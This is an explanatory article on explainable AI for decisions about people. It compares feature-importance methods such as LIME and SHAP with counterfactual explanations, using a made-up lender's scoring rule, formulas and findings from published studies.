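# Feature-importance scores or counterfactual explanations: which form should an algorithmic explanation take?

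## What is an algorithmic explanation, and what is it for?

An algorithmic explanation is an account of why a computer system produced a particular answer about a person. People most often want one after a refusal, such as when a lender turns down a loan application, an employer screens out a candidate or a public agency denies a benefit. The explanation usually takes one of two forms. A feature-importance explanation lists how much each fact about the person raised or lowered the system's score. A counterfactual explanation names a change in those facts that would have led to a different decision. Researchers have argued about the merits of the two forms since 2017, often with different readers and uses in mind.

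### From features to a decision

Credit scoring is the standard example. *Credit scoring*, Federal Reserve testimony to the US Congress (Braunstein, 2010), defined it as a statistical method for quantifying the likelihood that a borrower will not repay. Lenders use these scores to approve and price mortgages, car loans and credit cards, and the scores also inform decisions about insurance, housing and jobs.

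The system uses features, which are items of information about a person, such as income or the number of late payments. A rule combines the features into a score. Analysts can write the rule by hand, but often a machine-learning program derives it from the records of past customers. The organisation then compares the score with a decision threshold, the lowest score that gets a yes. Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2026), in *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World*, give notation that fits most such systems. A function f takes one person's features x and returns a score f(x), and the answer is yes if f(x) ≥ t, where t is the threshold.

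Take a made-up lender that uses three features and this rule:

Score = 20 + income − debt − 10 × missed payments

Income and debt are in thousands, and the lender approves anyone who scores 50 or more. An applicant with an income of 40, a debt of 10 and one missed payment scores 20 + 40 − 10 − 10 = 40, which is ten points short, so the lender refuses the loan. The applicant is the decision subject, the person the decision is about.

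Anyone can check this rule by hand, which makes it a useful example but an unrealistic one. Here, another thousand in income always adds one point, whatever the person's debts. In a system built by machine learning, the effect of income may depend on the debt or vanish above some level, and no short formula will capture it. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, trained a small neural network (a program that passes numbers through layers of simple connected units) to predict law students' first-year grades from their race, earlier grades and entrance exam scores. By their count, even this network had 941 weights, and the leading networks of the time had more than ten million parameters.

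The threshold matters for explanation because it discards information. An applicant who scores 49 and one who scores 5 receive the same refusal. One might therefore want to explain either the score of 40 or the refusal, and the two formats divide roughly along this line. Ramon, Vermeire and colleagues note in *Understanding Consumer Preferences for Explanations Generated by XAI Algorithms* (2021) that feature-importance methods rank features by their contribution to the score behind the decision. A counterfactual describes changes that would move the applicant across the threshold.

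### Explaining one decision after the fact

With a rule this simple, the lender could print the formula on the refusal letter. Real lenders resist doing that because they regard their rules as trade secrets and worry that applicants would game them. A formula with millions of parameters would also be useless to the applicant. Researchers therefore generally assume that an explanation has to be informative about one case without revealing the whole decision rule, as Upadhyay, Lakkaraju and Gajos note in *Counterfactual Explanations May Not Be the Best Algorithmic Recourse Approach*.

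The applicant instead gets the output of a second procedure run on the finished system. Mittelstadt, Russell and Wachter (2018), in *Explaining Explanations in AI*, distinguish this post-hoc explanation of how a model behaved and why from transparency, which concerns how the model works inside. They also distinguish global explanations, which cover every decision a system can make, from local ones, which cover a single decision or a few similar ones. Feature-importance scores for one applicant and counterfactuals are both post-hoc and local, so even an accurate account of one refusal is no evidence that the system as a whole deserves trust. Post-hoc explanation also leaves the choice of format open. As Ramon and colleagues observe, a lender whose decisions come from a random forest (many decision trees whose answers the program combines) can still explain them with counterfactuals.

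For the refused applicant, a feature-importance explanation could read:

> Your income raised your score by 40 points, your debt lowered it by 10, and your missed payment lowered it by 10.

And a counterfactual explanation could read:

> If your income had been 50,000 instead of 40,000, you would have received the loan.

Both sentences are true. The numbers in the first depend on a baseline, the person or group with which the method compares the applicant, in this case an imaginary person with no income, no debt and no missed payments. The second is one of several sentences that the lender could truthfully have sent, because clearing the debt or having no missed payment would also have brought the score to 50. The applicant learns from the feature-importance sentence that all three features counted, but not how close the application came to approval. The counterfactual shows exactly what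 change would have been enough, but gives no information about the debt or the missed payment.

Lenders in the United States have long used a simpler form of explanation than feature-importance scores or counterfactuals. Credit law requires them to give principal reasons, also called reason codes, which are a short list of the features that counted most against the applicant, without numbers. *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons* (Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan, 2019) quotes a typical entry: "income insufficient for amount of credit requested". Principal reasons closely resemble feature-importance scores because they identify the features that counted without giving the applicant a target to reach.

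### What people want an explanation for

Wachter and colleagues proposed three aims for explanations to decision subjects: helping them understand why they got the decision they did, giving them grounds to contest it, and showing them what to change to get a better result. A fourth use, checking the system for error or bias, mostly serves people other than decision subjects.

Understanding a decision can matter even when it changes nothing. Barocas and colleagues link principal reasons to procedural justice, the idea that people deserve to know which factors dominated a decision about them. On that view, a loan applicant who was rejected mainly for a missed payment should be told so, even if the quickest way to get a loan is to earn more. This kind of explanation serves to justify the decision rather than to guide the next application, as a counterfactual does.

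Contesting means arguing that the decision was wrong or unlawful. *Credit where credit is due* (Belton, Bogiatzis-Gibbons and colleagues, 2025), a research note for the UK's Financial Conduct Authority, distinguishes two errors that an applicant might want to challenge: incorrect data and a flaw in the decision logic. Suppose the missed payment belongs to somebody else with a similar name. The applicant's true score is then 50, and the lender should have approved the loan. To discover this, the applicant needs to see the data the lender used. Or suppose every figure is right, but the applicant has large savings and the rule ignores savings. To challenge the rule, the applicant needs to know which factors it includes.

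*Conceptualising Contestability* (2021) suggests that an explanation may be good enough for deciding whether to contest a decision but not for the review that follows. It gives counterfactuals as an example, since they are unlikely to contain enough information for a court case. It adds that an organisation could in theory shape an explanation so that fewer people contest.

Recourse is the ability to get a better decision by changing something about one's own situation. For example, an applicant who is refused a loan accepts the refusal and tries again with a higher income or less debt. Upadhyay and colleagues distinguish recourse, which assumes that the applicant must change, from contesting, in which someone demands a change in the lender or the lender's rule.

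An explanation can serve one of these purposes and fail the other. For the applicant whose record contains someone else's missed payment, the sentence about an income of 50,000 sets a target they should never have had to meet and gives no hint of the mistake. The counterfactual about the missed payment would have let them spot the error at once. Wachter and colleagues say that counterfactuals can guide people to the data they should check, but this works only if the counterfactual mentions the incorrect entry. The feature-importance sentence covers all three features, so it would have exposed the error, though a short list drawn from hundreds of features might not.

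Checking a system for bias requires data from many cases. Wachter and colleagues think that large-scale statistical analysis is likely to uncover systematic bias better than explanations of individual decisions can. Braunstein describes a 2007 Federal Reserve study that illustrates this. Staff combined more than 300,000 credit records with demographic data, built their own scoring model, and re-estimated it in versions neutral to race, ethnicity, sex and age. Making the model neutral to race, ethnicity or sex had almost no effect on average group scores. Making it neutral to age shifted them slightly, and staff traced the shift to a single feature, the length of a person's credit history, which served partly as a proxy for age. An explanation in an individual refusal letter, whatever its format, probably could not have revealed this.

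### Who receives the explanation

The recipient of an explanation is often someone other than the decision subject. Mittelstadt and colleagues contrast the questions that different recipients ask. A decision subject may ask whether they were treated fairly, or what to do differently next time. A system's builders ask whether it works as intended and complies with equality law.

A professional user, such as a loan officer who sees the score before deciding or a doctor with a diagnostic system, still has to make a decision and may be able to overrule the system. *Legally-Informed Explainable AI* (2025) describes such professionals as buffers between AI recommendations and more vulnerable people, and argues that they need help understanding their own legal liability. Professionals also ask different questions from the people subject to the decision. Günther and colleagues imagine a doctor who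 asks what the system would predict if the patient's blood pressure were different, a question that concerns treatment and has little to do with fairness or appeal. Upadhyay and colleagues warn against applying findings about professionals to decision subjects, who learn of a decision someone else has already made and usually get less information.

Auditors, whether they work for the firm or for a regulator, look at the whole system. According to Braunstein, Federal Reserve examiners review every factor in a bank's own scoring system to make sure it leaves out prohibited factors such as race and sex. They then ask whether any remaining factor stands in for a prohibited one or has a disparate impact, meaning it weighs more heavily on a protected group. If a factor looks doubtful, they may examine how well it predicts repayment and whether the bank could use another instead.

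*Meaningful XAI Based on User-Centric Design Methodology* (2023) derives the purposes of explanation from legal requirements and divides them similarly. According to the paper, people who oversee individual results need local explanations, controlling a system's performance requires global ones, and contesting a decision requires both. If that is right, neither a list of feature-importance scores nor a counterfactual is enough for a decision subject who wants to contest, since both are local.

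Organisations also have uses for explanations. The recipients described in *Beware of "Explanations" of AI* (2025) include managers, who want explanations partly to justify a system's outputs to customers. A customer looking for a mistake wants something different from the same explanation.

### Where the dispute came from

Machine-learning researchers introduced the best-known feature-importance tools in 2016 and 2017, mainly for developers and professional users. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) presented LIME, which fits a simple model to a system's behaviour around one case and uses it to give each feature a weight. In one demonstration, a program sorted online discussion posts into "Christianity" and "Atheism" with 94% accuracy. LIME showed that it relied on words such as "Posting" and "Host", which have no connection to either subject. "Posting" appeared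 in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were in the atheism class, so a developer could see that the program was relying on a quirk of the dataset and know what to fix. The paper's example of a professional user is a doctor, who sees which symptoms counted for and against a diagnosis of flu and can then decide whether to trust it.

Lundberg and Lee (2017) followed with SHAP in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*. SHAP computes feature-importance scores using the Shapley value, a formula from game theory, and brings six earlier methods, including LIME, under one definition. They wanted predictions to be interpretable so that people could trust a model appropriately, see how to improve it, and understand the process behind the data. Neither team set out to help refused applicants appeal or reapply.

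Wachter and colleagues started from that applicant. In their example, a person with an income of £30,000 is told that an income of £45,000 would have secured the loan. They saw an explanation as a means to help someone act, and they doubted that methods which approximate a model around one case would do this, because the usefulness of such methods "outside of model debugging by expert programmers is unclear". They showed that these approximations can give widely varying estimates of a feature's importance even when there is only one feature. An applicant can use a counterfactual without understanding the model's internal logic. Lawyers were also arguing at the time over whether the European Union's data protection regulation, the GDPR, contained a right to explanation, and counterfactuals would let organisations explain decisions without disclosing how their systems worked.

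Both formats then spread well beyond their first audiences. SHAP became one of the most widely used explanation methods, according to Günther and colleagues, and Upadhyay and colleagues count more than 350 algorithms for generating counterfactuals since the 2017 proposal. Ramon and colleagues noted in 2021 that most explanation methods had come from the computer scientist's point of view and that research rarely considered what consumers preferred. Barocas and colleagues compared counterfactuals with principal reasons and found "no natural way to choose" between them. They added that people rarely discuss the choice or even recognise it as a choice.

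## How do feature-importance scores work, and what is the case for them?

LIME and SHAP, the two best-known procedures for computing feature-importance scores, measure different things.

### LIME: a simple model fitted near one case

LIME needs no access to a system's inner workings, only the ability to submit cases and read off the answers. To explain one case, Ribeiro and colleagues proceed as follows:

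1. Make many altered copies of the case, for example by deleting words from a text at random.
2. Run every copy through the system and record the answer.
3. Give each copy a weight, which shrinks as the copy becomes less like the original.
4. Fit a linear model (a weighted sum of features) to those answers, allowing it only a handful of features.
5. Report the coefficients of the linear model as the explanation.

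In symbols, LIME chooses the simple model g that minimises L(f, g, π) + Ω(g). L is the squared difference between the outputs of g and those of the real system f, weighted by the closeness π of each copy, and Ω is a penalty for complexity. The made-up lender's rule is 20 + income − debt − 10 × missed payments, so a linear model fitted directly to the three features would recover its weights exactly.

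Most systems are not linear, so the fit holds only near the case. Ribeiro and colleagues tested LIME on models that could use at most ten features per case, and it found more than 90% of the features those models used. They concede that if a system is strongly non-linear even close to the case, there may be no linear model that describes it faithfully. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) shows that sampling random copies of the case also adds uncertainty to the explanation, so two runs on the same applicant can produce different coefficients.

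### SHAP: dividing the gap between a case and a baseline

SHAP divides the difference between a baseline score and the applicant's score among the features, treating them as players in a game. Its formula goes back to Lloyd Shapley, who in 1953 proposed a way to share the proceeds of a joint effort among the players.

Let N be the set of all n features and S any subset of them. Let v(S) be the system's score when the features in S have the applicant's values and all the others have the baseline's. The Shapley value of feature i is then

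φᵢ = Σ over all S not containing i of [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S with i added) − v(S) ]

The second bracket is the change in the score when feature i switches from the baseline's value to the applicant's, after the features in S have switched. The first bracket is the probability that exactly those features come before i when the features switch in random order. The Shapley value is therefore the average change in the score from switching feature i, over all possible orders.

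Suppose the lender's average applicant has an income of 50, a debt of 8 and 0.2 missed payments, and so scores 60. The refused applicant has an income of 40, a debt of 10 and 1 missed payment, and scores 40. Switching income from the average to the applicant's value lowers the score from 60 to 50, then switching debt lowers it to 48, and switching missed payments lowers it to 40. The feature-importance scores are therefore −10 for income, −2 for debt and −8 for missed payments. The other five possible orders give the same scores, because each feature in this rule has the same effect whatever the others are. For linear rules like this one, Lundberg and Lee skip the averaging over orders and multiply each feature's weight by the difference between the applicant's value and the average. For missed payments, that is −10 × (1 − 0.2) = −8.

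Shapley proved that his formula is the only one that satisfies four axioms:

- Efficiency, which Lundberg and Lee call local accuracy, guarantees that the scores add up to the gap between the case and the baseline. Here −10 − 2 − 8 = −20, which is exactly 40 − 60.
- Symmetry guarantees equal scores for two features that make the same difference in every combination.
- The dummy axiom guarantees a score of zero for a feature that never makes a difference.
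- Additivity guarantees that if a system sums the outputs of two models, a feature's score is the sum of its scores in each.

Efficiency is the most useful axiom for a recipient, because it means the list accounts for the whole gap, with no remainder and nothing counted twice. Additivity is harder to defend. Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020), in *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*, quote game theorists who call it "mathematically convenient". Without it, though, splitting the gap equally among all features that have any effect would satisfy the other axioms, and such a split would be useless.

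Lundberg and Lee derive the same formula using a property they call consistency, which requires that a feature's score not fall if the model changes so that the feature contributes at least as much as before in every combination. *Explainable AI for Trees* (2019) gives Saabas values, an earlier technique for decision trees, as an example of a method that fails this test. Saabas values add up correctly but do not average over all orders, so a feature's score can fall even when the feature comes to matter more.

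The averaging takes a lot of computation, because the number of subsets doubles with every added feature and passes a million at twenty features. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, put the practical limit for exact computation at about twenty. Kernel SHAP avoids the full calculation by using a regression like LIME's. Lundberg and Lee, who developed it, proved that a particular weighting of the altered copies makes the regression coefficients equal the Shapley values, so a sample of copies gives an estimate. A variant called TreeSHAP quickly computes exact values for models built from decision trees.

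### The baseline can change the top reason

The lender could sensibly compare the refused applicant with people who were only just approved, instead of with the average applicant. Suppose these people typically have an income of 42, a debt of 9 and no missed payments, which gives a score of 53.

| | Refused applicant | Average applicant | Feature-importance score | Applicant just above the threshold | Feature-importance score |
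|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 40 | 50 | −10 | 42 | −2 |
| Debt | 10 | 8 | −2 | 9 | −1 |
| Missed payments | 1 | 0.2 | −8 | 0 | −10 |
| Total | 40 | 60 | −20 | 53 | −13 |

The rule, the applicant and the decision are the same in both comparisons, but the top reason changes from income to missed payments. In the earlier comparison with an imaginary person who had no income, income even counted in the applicant's favour. All of these numbers are correct, but they account for different gaps in score, such as the gap between the applicant and people in general or the gap between the applicant and people who narrowly passed.

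Kumar and colleagues read Shapley values as an answer to "why this score rather than the average score?" They add that the average may not describe anyone; nobody has 0.2 missed payments, for example. Sarpong and Commey reply that dependence on the baseline is a fault only if whoever reports the scores does not state the baseline or presents the result as the only correct one. That seems right mathematically, but the axioms do not specify a baseline, so a lender can choose the one that produces the reasons easiest to defend.

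A list of principal reasons ranks features by their importance scores but leaves out the numbers. The refused applicant's list is income, missed payments and debt when the comparison is with the average applicant, and missed payments, income and debt when it is with those just above the threshold. The list doesn't show that income and missed payments nearly tied in the first comparison, or that missed payments outweighed everything else in the second. It also omits features that counted in the applicant's favour.

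### The case for the format

A full list of feature-importance scores gives a direction and a weight for every feature the system used. If the scores don't add up to the gap between the system's output and the baseline, the list is incomplete or wrong.

The coverage also helps people notice an input that is mistaken or should not be there. Ribeiro and colleagues cite a medical dataset in which the patient's ID number was strongly correlated with the diagnosis. A model trained on it would look accurate but be useless for new patients. Someone looking only at the predictions would struggle to see why, but a list of feature-importance scores would include the ID number.

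The developers of LIME, a feature-importance method, trained a deliberately bad image classifier on 20 photographs, chosen so that every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. They then showed ten of its predictions, two of them wrong, to 27 graduate students who had taken a machine-learning course. Ten students trusted the classifier, and 12 mentioned snow as something it might be using. After LIME highlighted the parts of each image that most influenced the prediction, three trusted it and 25 mentioned snow. The effect is large, but the same students answered both times, no comparison group saw another kind of explanation, and the students all knew beforehand that classifiers can rely on irrelevant patterns.

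A second experiment used online workers without that training. They had to choose between the program that used words such as "Posting" to tell "Christianity" posts from "Atheism" posts and a version trained without many of those misleading words. The new version scored lower on the original test data (88.6% against 94%) but higher on fresh web pages (69.0% against 57.3%). Workers who saw explanations for a few documents were good at picking the program that did better on the fresh pages, even though it had scored lower on the original test data. The evidence for SHAP is weaker. Kumar and colleagues cite a 2019 user study by Weerts and others, which found no evidence that SHAP helped people judge whether individual predictions were correct.

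Finally, feature-importance scores do not prescribe any action. A list of scores can include age, which the applicant cannot change, or somebody else's missed payment, without implying that the applicant should act on it. This suits a person who wants an account of the decision or who thinks the lender should change. The drawback is that people may still read the scores as advice, though they were not designed for that purpose.

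### Interactions and correlated features

In the lender's rule, a missed payment lowers the score by 10 points whatever the applicant earns. Suppose the lender now deducts a further 12 points from anyone who has both an income below 45 and a missed payment. The refused applicant's score drops to 28. Suppose SHAP compares them with someone who has an income of 50, a debt of 8 and no missed payments, and who scores 62. If income is changed to the applicant's value first, it lowers the score by 10 points, and the missed payment then lowers it by 22 because it triggers the penalty. If the missed payment is changed first, it lowers the score by 10 and income lowers it by 22. SHAP averages the orders and gives each feature −16, so they share the penalty equally. If the comparison is with the person on 42, whose income is already below 45, SHAP assigns the whole penalty to the missed payment.

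An equal split is a reasonable convention, but it can hide large differences between the features' values. Kumar and colleagues consider a model that multiplies independent features, each of which averages zero. Every feature gets the same share, whatever its value. If there are two features, with values 0.1 and 10, the product is 1 and each receives 0.5.

Correlated features cause a different problem. Suppose the lender's system also uses the ratio of debt to income. Switching income to 50 without changing the ratio creates a person who cannot exist. The system was not trained on such people, but its outputs for them still affect the feature-importance scores. Kumar and colleagues describe how other researchers exploited this by building models that discriminated illegally against real people but not in the artificial cases that Kernel SHAP generates, so the explanations looked fair.

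The alternative is to average the system's scores over realistic people who share the applicant's known values. Researchers call this the conditional version of SHAP, and they call the method that switches features independently the interventional version. The conditional version avoids scoring impossible people, but it can give weight to a feature that the system doesn't use. For example, a postcode may receive an importance score merely because it predicts income. Some researchers welcome this because it exposes proxies for race or class, while others find it paradoxical to assign importance to a feature that has no effect on the output.

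Conditional scores also depend on how the lender organises its data. Suppose the lender stores the missed payment in two columns that always match. Its decisions stay the same, but under the formula that Kumar and colleagues derive for duplicate features, income's share of the 12-point penalty rises from 6 points to 8, while the missed payment's falls from 6 to 4, 2 for each copy. Kumar and colleagues call the choice between conditional and interventional scores a catch-22. Sarpong and Commey recommend using the interventional version by default for tables of personal data, and also discussing the conditional version where features are closely linked.

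Another solution is to score groups of features. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves that scores for single features fail even on very simple functions if these contain one group of correlated features, and that scores for whole groups can succeed. A lender could give one score to "payment history" rather than a dozen to its parts, but this would make a single wrong entry harder to spot.

### Attribution is not the effect of a change

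The missed payment has a feature-importance score of −8 relative to the average applicant, but erasing it would raise the applicant's score by 10. The numbers differ because the average applicant has 0.2 missed payments, which lower that applicant's score by 2 points. So even with a linear rule, the feature-importance score is not the gain from fixing the feature.

The sign of a feature-importance score can also mislead when the rule is curved. Kumar and colleagues give the example f(x) = 2 − (x − 1)², where x and f(x) both average 0 across the population. A person with x = 1 has f(x) = 2, the highest possible value, so x receives a feature-importance score of +2. Any change in x would lower f(x), but the person might conclude that raising x further would help, because their x is above average and counts in their favour.

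Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, turned such examples into a general result. Two lenders might both score an income of 40,000 ten points lower than one of 50,000. At one lender every extra thousand raises the score, while at the other the score falls as income rises from 38,000 to 42,000 and then climbs steeply. For an applicant earning 40,000, SHAP gives income a value of −10 at both lenders when the baseline is a person earning 50,000. An applicant who sees only that number cannot tell whether earning 41,000 would help or hurt.

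The theorem treats this as a test between two hypotheses, for example that a small increase in the feature raises the score or that it lowers it. Sensitivity and specificity measure how reliably the test identifies each hypothesis when it is true. A coin flip gets 0.5 on each, for a total of 1. Bilodeau and colleagues proved that no test based only on the output of a complete and linear method can guarantee a total above 1. "Complete" means that the importance scores add up to the gap from the baseline, and "linear" means that features which do not interact get the scores they would get on their own. SHAP meets both conditions. Completeness, its most attractive guarantee, is part of the problem, because scores that must add up to the gap from a distant baseline depend on how the system behaves far from the applicant.

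The proof covers the worst case among all models flexible enough to bend in this way, which include ordinary neural networks but not linear models. Bilodeau and colleagues also found errors outside that worst case. For a family of simple curves, they show that the sign of the score is wrong at least a quarter of the time on average. They also trained neural networks on eight standard datasets and found that SHAP did little better than guessing at showing which direction of change would raise the output. Methods that use only inputs close to the case being explained, such as LIME, could do better on simple tabular data but did no better than chance on images. The researchers suggest changing the feature and running the system again to see what happens.

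These results weaken the case for using feature-importance scores to guide action much more than the case for using them to explain why an applicant scored lower than a stated baseline, since SHAP is designed to divide that difference among the features. *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* and *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability*, both from 2023, challenge the scores even as explanations. They call a feature relevant if it appears in at least one irreducible rule that explains the prediction, and prove that an irrelevant feature can receive a higher Shapley value than a relevant one. But their definition covers only features that help settle the decision, and a feature can change the score without doing so.

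Feature-importance scores also describe the system, not the world. Sarpong and Commey cite applied papers that claim a feature "caused" a prediction or matters more for the underlying phenomenon, and they argue that no standard method supports such claims without strong extra assumptions. A score of −10 for income does not show that low income makes people default, or what would happen if the applicant found a better-paid job. Changing jobs might also reset their length of employment and change other features the lender uses.

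### Stating the choices

Sarpong and Commey's survey, published in July 2026, is the most systematic reply to the critics. They sort the methods by the choices built into them, such as the baseline, what it means for a feature to be absent and how altered copies are generated, and they trace most of the known failures to unstated choices. They therefore propose a checklist of ten items to report with any set of scores, including the exact output being explained, the definition and grouping of features, the baseline, the number of samples, a test of faithfulness and the failures likely in that setting. Their example for a credit-risk model with 14 features uses 1,000 people from the training data as the baseline. It includes a warning that income and the debt-to-income ratio are correlated at 0.71, so the scores understate their joint effect.

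The checklist is proposed for researchers and reviewers. It would make scores easier to interpret and reproduce, but disclosure does not make an estimate accurate. Katakam (2026), in *AGOP-IxG*, notes that people typically choose among these methods by convention rather than measured fidelity, because real data come with no correct answer to compare against. Katakam, who works at the credit company Credit Karma, built artificial tasks that do have one and compared each method's ranking of features with the correct ranking. The measure was rank correlation, which is 1 when the two orders match and 0 when they are unrelated. On a linear task, SHAP reached 0.64 and LIME 0.70. On a task with many interactions between features, they fell to 0.47 and 0.23. The comparison is somewhat unfair to SHAP, because on the interaction task Katakam defined the correct answer by the local slope of the true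 function rather than by Shapley's averaging. Katakam was also promoting a rival method based on slopes.

### Equally accurate models can give different reasons

Lenders usually have several models that predict about equally well. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (Thackshanaramana B, March 2026) examined whether such models also produce the same explanations. It used 24 datasets and five types of model, four built from decision trees and one linear (logistic regression). Average accuracy ranged from 79% to 83%. The study compared the models' SHAP scores pair by pair, using only the cases where all five made the same prediction. These were about 68% of the total and gave 93,510 comparisons.

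In 35.4% of the pairs, the rank correlation was below 0.5, the study's threshold for substantial disagreement. The average correlation was 0.676 between two tree models but only 0.415 between a tree model and a linear one. The differences affected features that people would notice, with 76.8% of pairs differing on at least one of the top three. On COMPAS, a dataset about predicting reoffending, the main factor for defendants whom one tree model rated high-risk was prior convictions in that model and age in the linear model. On a dataset about income, sex was usually among the top three features for the linear model but not for the tree model, so an auditor might flag one model and pass the other.

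Thackshanaramana B attributes the gap to the class of model. Trees can represent interactions and linear models cannot, so they may reach the same answer in different ways. A follow-up with identical training data seems to confirm this, with perfect agreement between pairs of tree models and agreement of 0.369 between tree and linear models. But the paired tree models differed only in their random seed, which doesn't affect that type of model by default, so the study may have compared each model with itself. The main study also used TreeSHAP for the trees and Kernel SHAP for the linear model, and these can treat correlated features differently. When LIME was used to explain both kinds of model, on five of the datasets, the gap shrank from 0.261 to 0.078. Thackshanaramana B attributes this to LIME's linear approximation, but part of the original gap could equally come from the explanation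 procedure.

The scores from different tree models still disagree considerably, but they may all be correct, because each list describes one model and two models can rely on different features. A refused applicant who learns that income counted most has learned something about this lender's model, but another equally accurate model might have given more weight to a different feature. As a safeguard, Thackshanaramana B proposes averaging the rank correlations between several models' explanations of the same case. When the average exceeded 0.7, a further model agreed with the explanation 89.2% of the time, compared with 34.1% when it was below 0.5. The thresholds come from the same data as these figures, and a lender with only one trained model cannot compute the average.

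## How do counterfactual explanations work, and what is the case for them?

A program produces a counterfactual explanation by searching for the smallest change to the applicant's data that would lead the system to approve them.

### The search

Wachter and colleagues adapted the procedure that trains a neural network. Training keeps the data fixed and adjusts the network's weights until its outputs match the known answers. The counterfactual search keeps the weights fixed and adjusts one person's features until the output matches the answer that person wanted. In symbols, it looks for the altered features x′ that solve

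min over x′, max over λ: λ × (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

Here x is the real applicant, f(x′) is the altered applicant's score, y′ is the target score and d is the distance between the two applicants. The squared term penalizes missing the target, d penalizes changing the applicant, and λ sets the balance between them. When λ is small, the best solution stays close to the applicant but misses the target, so the program increases λ and solves the problem again until the score is close enough to y′. It also starts from several random points, because when the scoring rule is curved, it may settle on a solution that is better than those nearby but not the best overall.

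The made-up lender's rule is 20 + income − debt − 10 × missed payments. For the refused applicant, with an income of 40, a debt of 10 and one missed payment, each of these changes raises the score from 40 to the required 50:

- raising income to 50
- clearing the debt
- having no missed payment
- raising income to 45 and cutting the debt to 5

All four make true counterfactuals. The applicant may receive only one, and the choice depends on d.

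### How the measure of distance changes the advice

Income, debt and missed payments have no common unit, so the distance needs a scale for each. Wachter and colleagues divide the change in every feature by that feature's typical spread in the data and add up the results:

d(x, x′) = Σ |xₖ − x′ₖ| / MADₖ

MADₖ is the median absolute deviation of feature k. Half of all people have a value within this distance of the median. A change therefore counts as small if people differ a lot on that feature.

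Suppose the scale is 12 for income and 4 for debt. Most applicants have no missed payments, so the median absolute deviation for that feature is zero, and the formula would divide by zero. The lender has to pick a scale instead, say 1. The table shows the distances with these scales, and again with the debt scale changed to 20.

| Change | Distance if the debt scale is 4 | Distance if the debt scale is 20 |
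|---|---|---|
| Income 50 | 0.83 | 0.83 |
| No missed payment | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Income 45 and debt 5 | 1.67 | 0.67 |
| No debt | 2.50 | 0.50 |

With a debt scale of 4, the nearest approved applicant is the one who earns 50,000, but with a scale of 20 it is the one with no debt. Whoever sets the scales therefore determines the advice. A lender might do so without noticing, for example by measuring the spread among homeowners instead of all its customers.

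Wachter and colleagues found much larger effects in their network for predicting law students' grades. They used three distances to find changes that would give each student an average predicted grade. One student had an earlier grade average of 2.7 and an entrance exam score of 18.3. With unscaled squared differences, the counterfactual had a grade average of 8.4, about twice the usual maximum. Grade averages span a much smaller range than exam scores, so even a large change in grade average adds little to an unscaled distance. Scaling the squared differences by each feature's spread produced a grade average of 2.9 and an exam score of 34.1. The formula above left the grade average unchanged and raised the exam score to 34.9. The researchers call that formula a sensible first choice, which users should refine for each subject and task.

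### Sparse, plausible and varied answers

A counterfactual is sparse if it changes few features, which makes it easier to put into a sentence. Measuring distance by adding up absolute differences encourages sparsity. Under a linear rule, the best single change is then always at least as near as any mixture of changes. Squaring the differences has the opposite effect, because one large change then adds more to the distance than several small ones. With scales of 12, 4 and 1, the nearest counterfactual by squared distance would give the refused applicant an income of 45.5, a debt of 9.4 and 0.6 missed payments.

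A search for counterfactuals can return impossible values, such as 0.6 of a missed payment. In the law-school search, the data recorded race as 0 or 1, but the program changed it to values such as 0.3 and −0.4. Wachter and colleagues solved this by running the search once with race fixed at 0 and once with it fixed at 1, then keeping the counterfactual closer to the person's original data.

Plausibility is the broader requirement that the altered applicant could exist. Ezzeddine, Ammar and colleagues (2026), in *Fair Recourse for All*, define a plausible counterfactual as one that is not an outlier and whose values lie within the range seen in the data. Values that are possible separately can be impossible together, so checking each feature's range is not enough. Sullivan and Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Explanation Hacking*, give the example of a medical system that suggests gaining weight while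 lowering one's body mass index.

Counterfactuals are most likely to fail as explanations when the input is an image. The search that produces them is nearly the same one researchers use to fool image classifiers, which looks for the smallest change that flips a label. That change is often too faint for a person to see, so it can satisfy the definition of a counterfactual without explaining anything. Wachter and colleagues therefore thought that counterfactuals for images needed more research before anyone could rely on them.

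Even a sparse and plausible counterfactual may be useless to a particular applicant if it concerns a fact that is accurate and that the applicant cannot change. Wachter and colleagues therefore recommend offering several diverse counterfactuals. Their method's random starting points produce some variety, but DiCE, a program that Mothilal, Sharma and Tan published in 2020, is designed to produce it. DiCE scores a set of candidates together, and the score is higher when the candidates are close to the applicant's data and differ from one another. A varied set for the refused applicant would include one sentence about income, one about debt and one about the missed payment, rather than three slightly different incomes.

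Another variant, the interval counterfactual, replaces single values with ranges within which every combination leads to approval. The usual search stops at the threshold, so an applicant who aimed for an income of 50,000 and reached 49,900 would still be rejected. With ranges, the lender could say "an income of at least 45,000 and a debt of no more than 5,000", because even the worst combination in those ranges scores 50. This gives the applicant some room for error, but it leaves out other routes to approval, such as an income of 50,000 with the debt unchanged.

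### From a counterfactual to a plan of action

"If you had not missed a payment, you would have received the loan" is true, but the applicant cannot go back and make the payment. Karimi, Schölkopf and Valera argued in 2021 that researchers had been too quick to infer what a person should do next from what would have had to be different in the past. Fang, Chen and Ansell (2026), in *Effort-Centric Fairness in Lending Decisions*, summarise the argument as saying that counterfactuals show people where they need to get to but not how to get there.

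The main difficulty is that changing one feature often changes others. Suppose the applicant uses a quarter of any extra income to pay off debt. Raising income by 8 then lowers the debt by 2, and the score reaches 50 at an income of 48. But if the better-paid job requires a car, and the applicant borrows a quarter of the extra income to buy one, then at an income of 50 the debt is 12.5 and the score is only 47.5, so the lender refuses again. The applicant would need an income of about 53.3. The ordinary counterfactual, an income of 50, is therefore higher than necessary in the first case and too low in the second.

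Causal recourse accounts for these knock-on effects in its search by using a structural causal model, a set of equations that describe how each feature depends on the others. The program first uses the applicant's data to calculate the part of each feature that the equations don't explain, which represents the applicant's own circumstances. It then replaces the equation for the feature the applicant would act on with the new value, and recalculates everything that depends on it. It searches for the action that leads to approval with the least effort, counting only the effort of what the applicant does directly.

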